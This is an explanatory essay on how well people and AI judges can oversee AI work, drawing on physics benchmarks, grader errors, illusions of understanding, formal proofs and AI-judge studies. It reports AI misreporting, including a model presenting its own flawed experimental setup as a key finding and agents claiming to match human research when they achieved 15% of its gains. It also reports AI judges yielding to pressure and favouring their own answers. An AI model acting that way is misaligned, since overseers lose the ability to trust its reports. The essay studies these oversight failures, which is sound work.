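A recent theoretical physics test gives some idea of how errors change as models improve. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists, each with a checkable answer. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. With web access and the ability to run code, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of about $2.33 each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46.

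Some of the weaker models' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert. For example, two of these models used formulas for five dimensions in a question about four. Opus's mistakes were subtler. On one problem it took its starting data from a relevant published paper, although the question had specified different data. A reader who checked the paper would have found the numbers there and might have felt reassured. But the comparison rests on very few cases, because Opus got only two problems wrong, apart from one that no model solved and another that it never finished.

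Astra's score at first looked lower because Chandra and colleagues judged that it had made errors on several more problems. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer matched the corrected one. The specialists were working in their own fields, on problems they had chosen and solved, so ignorance of the subject can't explain their mistakes.

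Nobody asked the specialists how sure they were, so it is unknown whether they had overrated their understanding, and anyone can make a mistake in a long calculation. But the episode fits the bottom row of the table. Once a model is right more often than its grader, a disagreement between them is more likely to come from the grader's mistake than the model's.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Yale physicists Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same thing on a larger scale. They reviewed answers that graders had marked wrong on three existing benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams. Of 152 cases, 148 were faults in the question, the reference solution or the grading, and only four were mistakes by the model. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference solution was written as the equivalent $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

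The reviewers looked only at questions on which every attempt by the model GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. A capable model will fail repeatedly on a question with a wrong reference solution, so the 97% doesn't mean that graders are nearly always wrong. The review also couldn't catch mistakes shared by the model and the answer key, because those answers count as correct and nobody has a reason to look again. That could have happened in TheoPhysEval too, particularly since some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems.

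In both projects, people could find the graders' errors because each problem had a definite answer that they could work out again. A false explanation of how ibuprofen lowers a fever may not conflict with anything the rater has in front of them, so they may see no reason to recheck it.

### Scientists who predict well and explain badly

Frank Keil, who ran the original Yale experiments with Rozenblit, has since argued that scientists have the illusion too. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) lists nine overlapping forms of it. Besides overrating their own knowledge, people may assume that the best experts fully understand something, or that whoever explains something understands it well. They may also think they know why something happens because they have a model that predicts it.

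In the 1690s, someone asked Isaac Newton which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. He calculated the right answer, but the reason he gave for it would have produced wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem. A grader who checked only the answer would have given him full marks.

Another example uses 1970s Canadian data on the average number of children per family to show how someone could check every number in a report and still accept a false conclusion.

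| Language at home | Quebec | Other provinces | All of Canada |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 1.80 | 2.14 | 1.85 |
| English | 1.64 | 1.97 | 1.95 |

French-speaking families were larger on average both in Quebec and outside it, but English-speaking families were larger in Canada as a whole. This was because about 85% of French-speaking families lived in Quebec, where families of both kinds were smaller, compared with 6% of English-speaking families. Suppose an AI model reported only the national averages and concluded that speaking English at home leads people to have more children. A rater could check that both averages were correct and approve the conclusion. To catch the mistake, the rater would have to think of dividing the families by province.

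Shiffrin and colleagues argue from examples like these and from their own experience of researchers misjudging how well they understand statistics. They don't measure how often scientists overrate themselves, so their claim that scientists usually do is a plausible opinion. The claim fits Fisher and Keil's finding that graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field.

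AI models now make mistakes of this kind in research that people have to review. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The 22% figure was accurate, so a reviewer who checked it could have accepted the finding. Epoch's staff recognised the flaw in the setup, but they run such experiments professionally, and other raters may lack that experience.

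Reviewers can't rely on a model to warn them about its failures either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from another Epoch AI project, answers its title question with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Agents in the project tried to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, and their best efforts achieved 15% of that technique's gains.

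### Proofs and tests that people need not follow

A computer can check some kinds of work. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so persuasive writing can't help a flawed proof pass. AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and their result came with a formal proof. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reports that Anthropic's AI built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

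A person still has to understand what the computer has proved. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. If whoever wrote the formal statement accidentally limited $n$ to multiples of 4, the checker would accept a proof of that much easier claim, which Fermat could prove. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion follows from them and the checker will accept the proof.

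Checking the statement is usually far less work than checking the proof, which makes oversight much easier. With Fermat's Last Theorem, a careful reader needs to understand one line and a few definitions instead of a proof that took centuries to find. But other statements depend on long chains of definitions, and readers might overrate how well they understand those. Someone who recognises the name of a theorem could easily feel that they know what the formal version means.

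Software tests leave a bigger gap, because they check only the cases someone thought to include. In the login example, answer A's lock passes 1,000 simultaneous attempts. But if the program never releases the lock when a user closes the browser halfway through, one abandoned login would keep everyone else out, and the test would not reveal it. The rater who ran the script would have good evidence that the crash was gone, and might take it as evidence that the program was sound.

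Testing a result also leaves its explanation unchecked. *PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems, requires derivations partly because getting the right number doesn't prove the argument is valid. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, compared language models' actions with their explanations on two technical tasks, making compiled programs run better and choosing settings for machine learning. On the task where the models could observe little of what determined the outcome, they often succeeded while naming the wrong cause, and their rate of successful actions was 31 percentage points higher than their rate of correct explanations. On the other task, they often diagnosed a problem correctly but failed to fix it, and the rate of correct explanations was 30 points higher.

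The explanations were equally coherent in both cases, so a reader couldn't have used their quality to tell which ones were true. With only two tasks, it is unclear how general the pattern is. But it suggests that raters should judge whether code works separately from whether the explanation of why it works is correct, and that a developer who rewards only working code shouldn't assume that correct explanations will follow.

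Developers can also use benchmarks instead of human judgement. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy, and scored the methods on public safety benchmarks. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues chose these faults because benchmarks could measure success, unlike tasks on which people might miss an AI agent's errors because their judgement is flawed.

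This means that whoever writes the benchmark now needs to understand the subject. A sycophancy test, for example, needs someone to decide which of a user's beliefs are false, and the Yale review shows that experts can leave many faults in a test. Chen and colleagues partly protect against such faults by also trying the best methods on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained against, in longer simulated conversations and on larger models. A method that only exploited a mistake in one test would probably fail some of the others.

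### AI judges

When no program can answer the question, developers can ask another AI model. It may know more chemistry than the salt rater and doesn't get tired, but it has its own weaknesses.

After the experiment with people, Wu tested fifteen AI models as judges. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices, then read a message that credited it with the opposite choice, along the lines of "Great, so you preferred Response A". Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. People had done far worse, but the models had an advantage because both answers and their own reasons were still in their context.

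Some models apparently relied on those reasons. When Wu had them first state only a choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false claim jumped from 1.5% to 51.7%. Only four of the fifteen models got significantly worse, and six stayed nearly perfect, although the abstract presents such a jump as the general result.

Social pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, the message described the model's choice correctly but urged the model to change it. Across the thirteen models with clean results, the median rate of switching was 91.4%. Switching isn't always a mistake, since many pairs in this dataset are close, but a judge that switches after nearly every objection isn't weighing the objections. This matters most when the judged model can reply, as in a debate, because a judge that gives a single verdict with no reply never faces that pressure.

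Models may also favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, every AI judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding the names would do little to reduce it.

Part of this may be error rather than favouritism, because a model that misunderstands a problem will write a wrong answer and then miss the mistake for the same reason. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separated the two by comparing each judge's verdicts on its own answers with its verdicts on those of similarly capable models. On one set of maths problems, the measured self-preference fell by an average of 99%. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, though, most of the eleven judges still favoured their own answers. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's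 character affect how it judges other models?*, found only a slight preference for stories from the judge's own model family.

When a judge approves its own mistake, the error gets through whether the cause is favouritism or a shared misunderstanding. Asking more copies of the same model won't help, just as adding raters doesn't help when they all fall for the same jargon. A stronger judge may not help either. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that more capable ones were no less biased towards themselves, and were sometimes more biased. It seems safer to use judges from several developers and to test each with planted errors, as one would test people.

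### Oversight without full understanding

One can object that overseers have never fully understood what they oversee. A hospital director can't perform most of the operations, but can compare surgeons' results and have specialists review the failures. On this view, raters and developers need a good estimate of how often a model's answers are right, and somebody who can investigate when one is wrong, but they don't need to understand why an answer is right.

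Aircraft manufacturers test wings in wind tunnels before using them, so they don't need a complete explanation of how the wings work. Shiffrin and colleagues report that even some of the scientists who make mathematical models of wings admit they can't fully explain them, though others disagree and point to the Navier–Stokes equations.

TheoPhysEval relied on division of labour. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems, so nobody involved could have checked them all. The project still found its mistakes because each disagreement went to the specialist who had supplied the problem. This works only if someone understands each part and disagreements about that part reach them.

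A track record can replace understanding only if people can recognise failures. If a model completes $n$ similar tasks without a known failure, its true failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. It would take 3,000 clean results to show a rate below 0.1%. But suppose the reviewers miss a share $f$ of the failures. The limit then becomes

$$\frac{3}{n(1-f)}$$

If reviewers miss 70% of failures ($f$ = 70%), the same 3,000 results show only that the failure rate is below about 0.33%. If they miss every failure, the record gives no evidence about the rate, however long it is. A developer who overestimates how well the reviewers understand the work will underestimate $f$ and trust the record too much.

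The wind tunnel avoids this problem because a bad wing performs badly whatever the engineers believe about it. Some AI work gives equally clear results, as when a program crashes or when the shoppers in the RLHS experiment soon found out what they had bought. For such work, the objection is largely right, and developers should spend more on observing outcomes than on teaching raters chemistry. The objection is weaker where outcomes arrive late or only the overseer's own judgement can identify a failure, as with a research report whose work nobody repeats.

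If people are to trust answers they don't understand, they also need to know whether they understand a given answer or only trust it. A rater who wrongly believes they understood an answer will record their approval as if it were an independent check, and the developer may then count that approval towards the model's track record.
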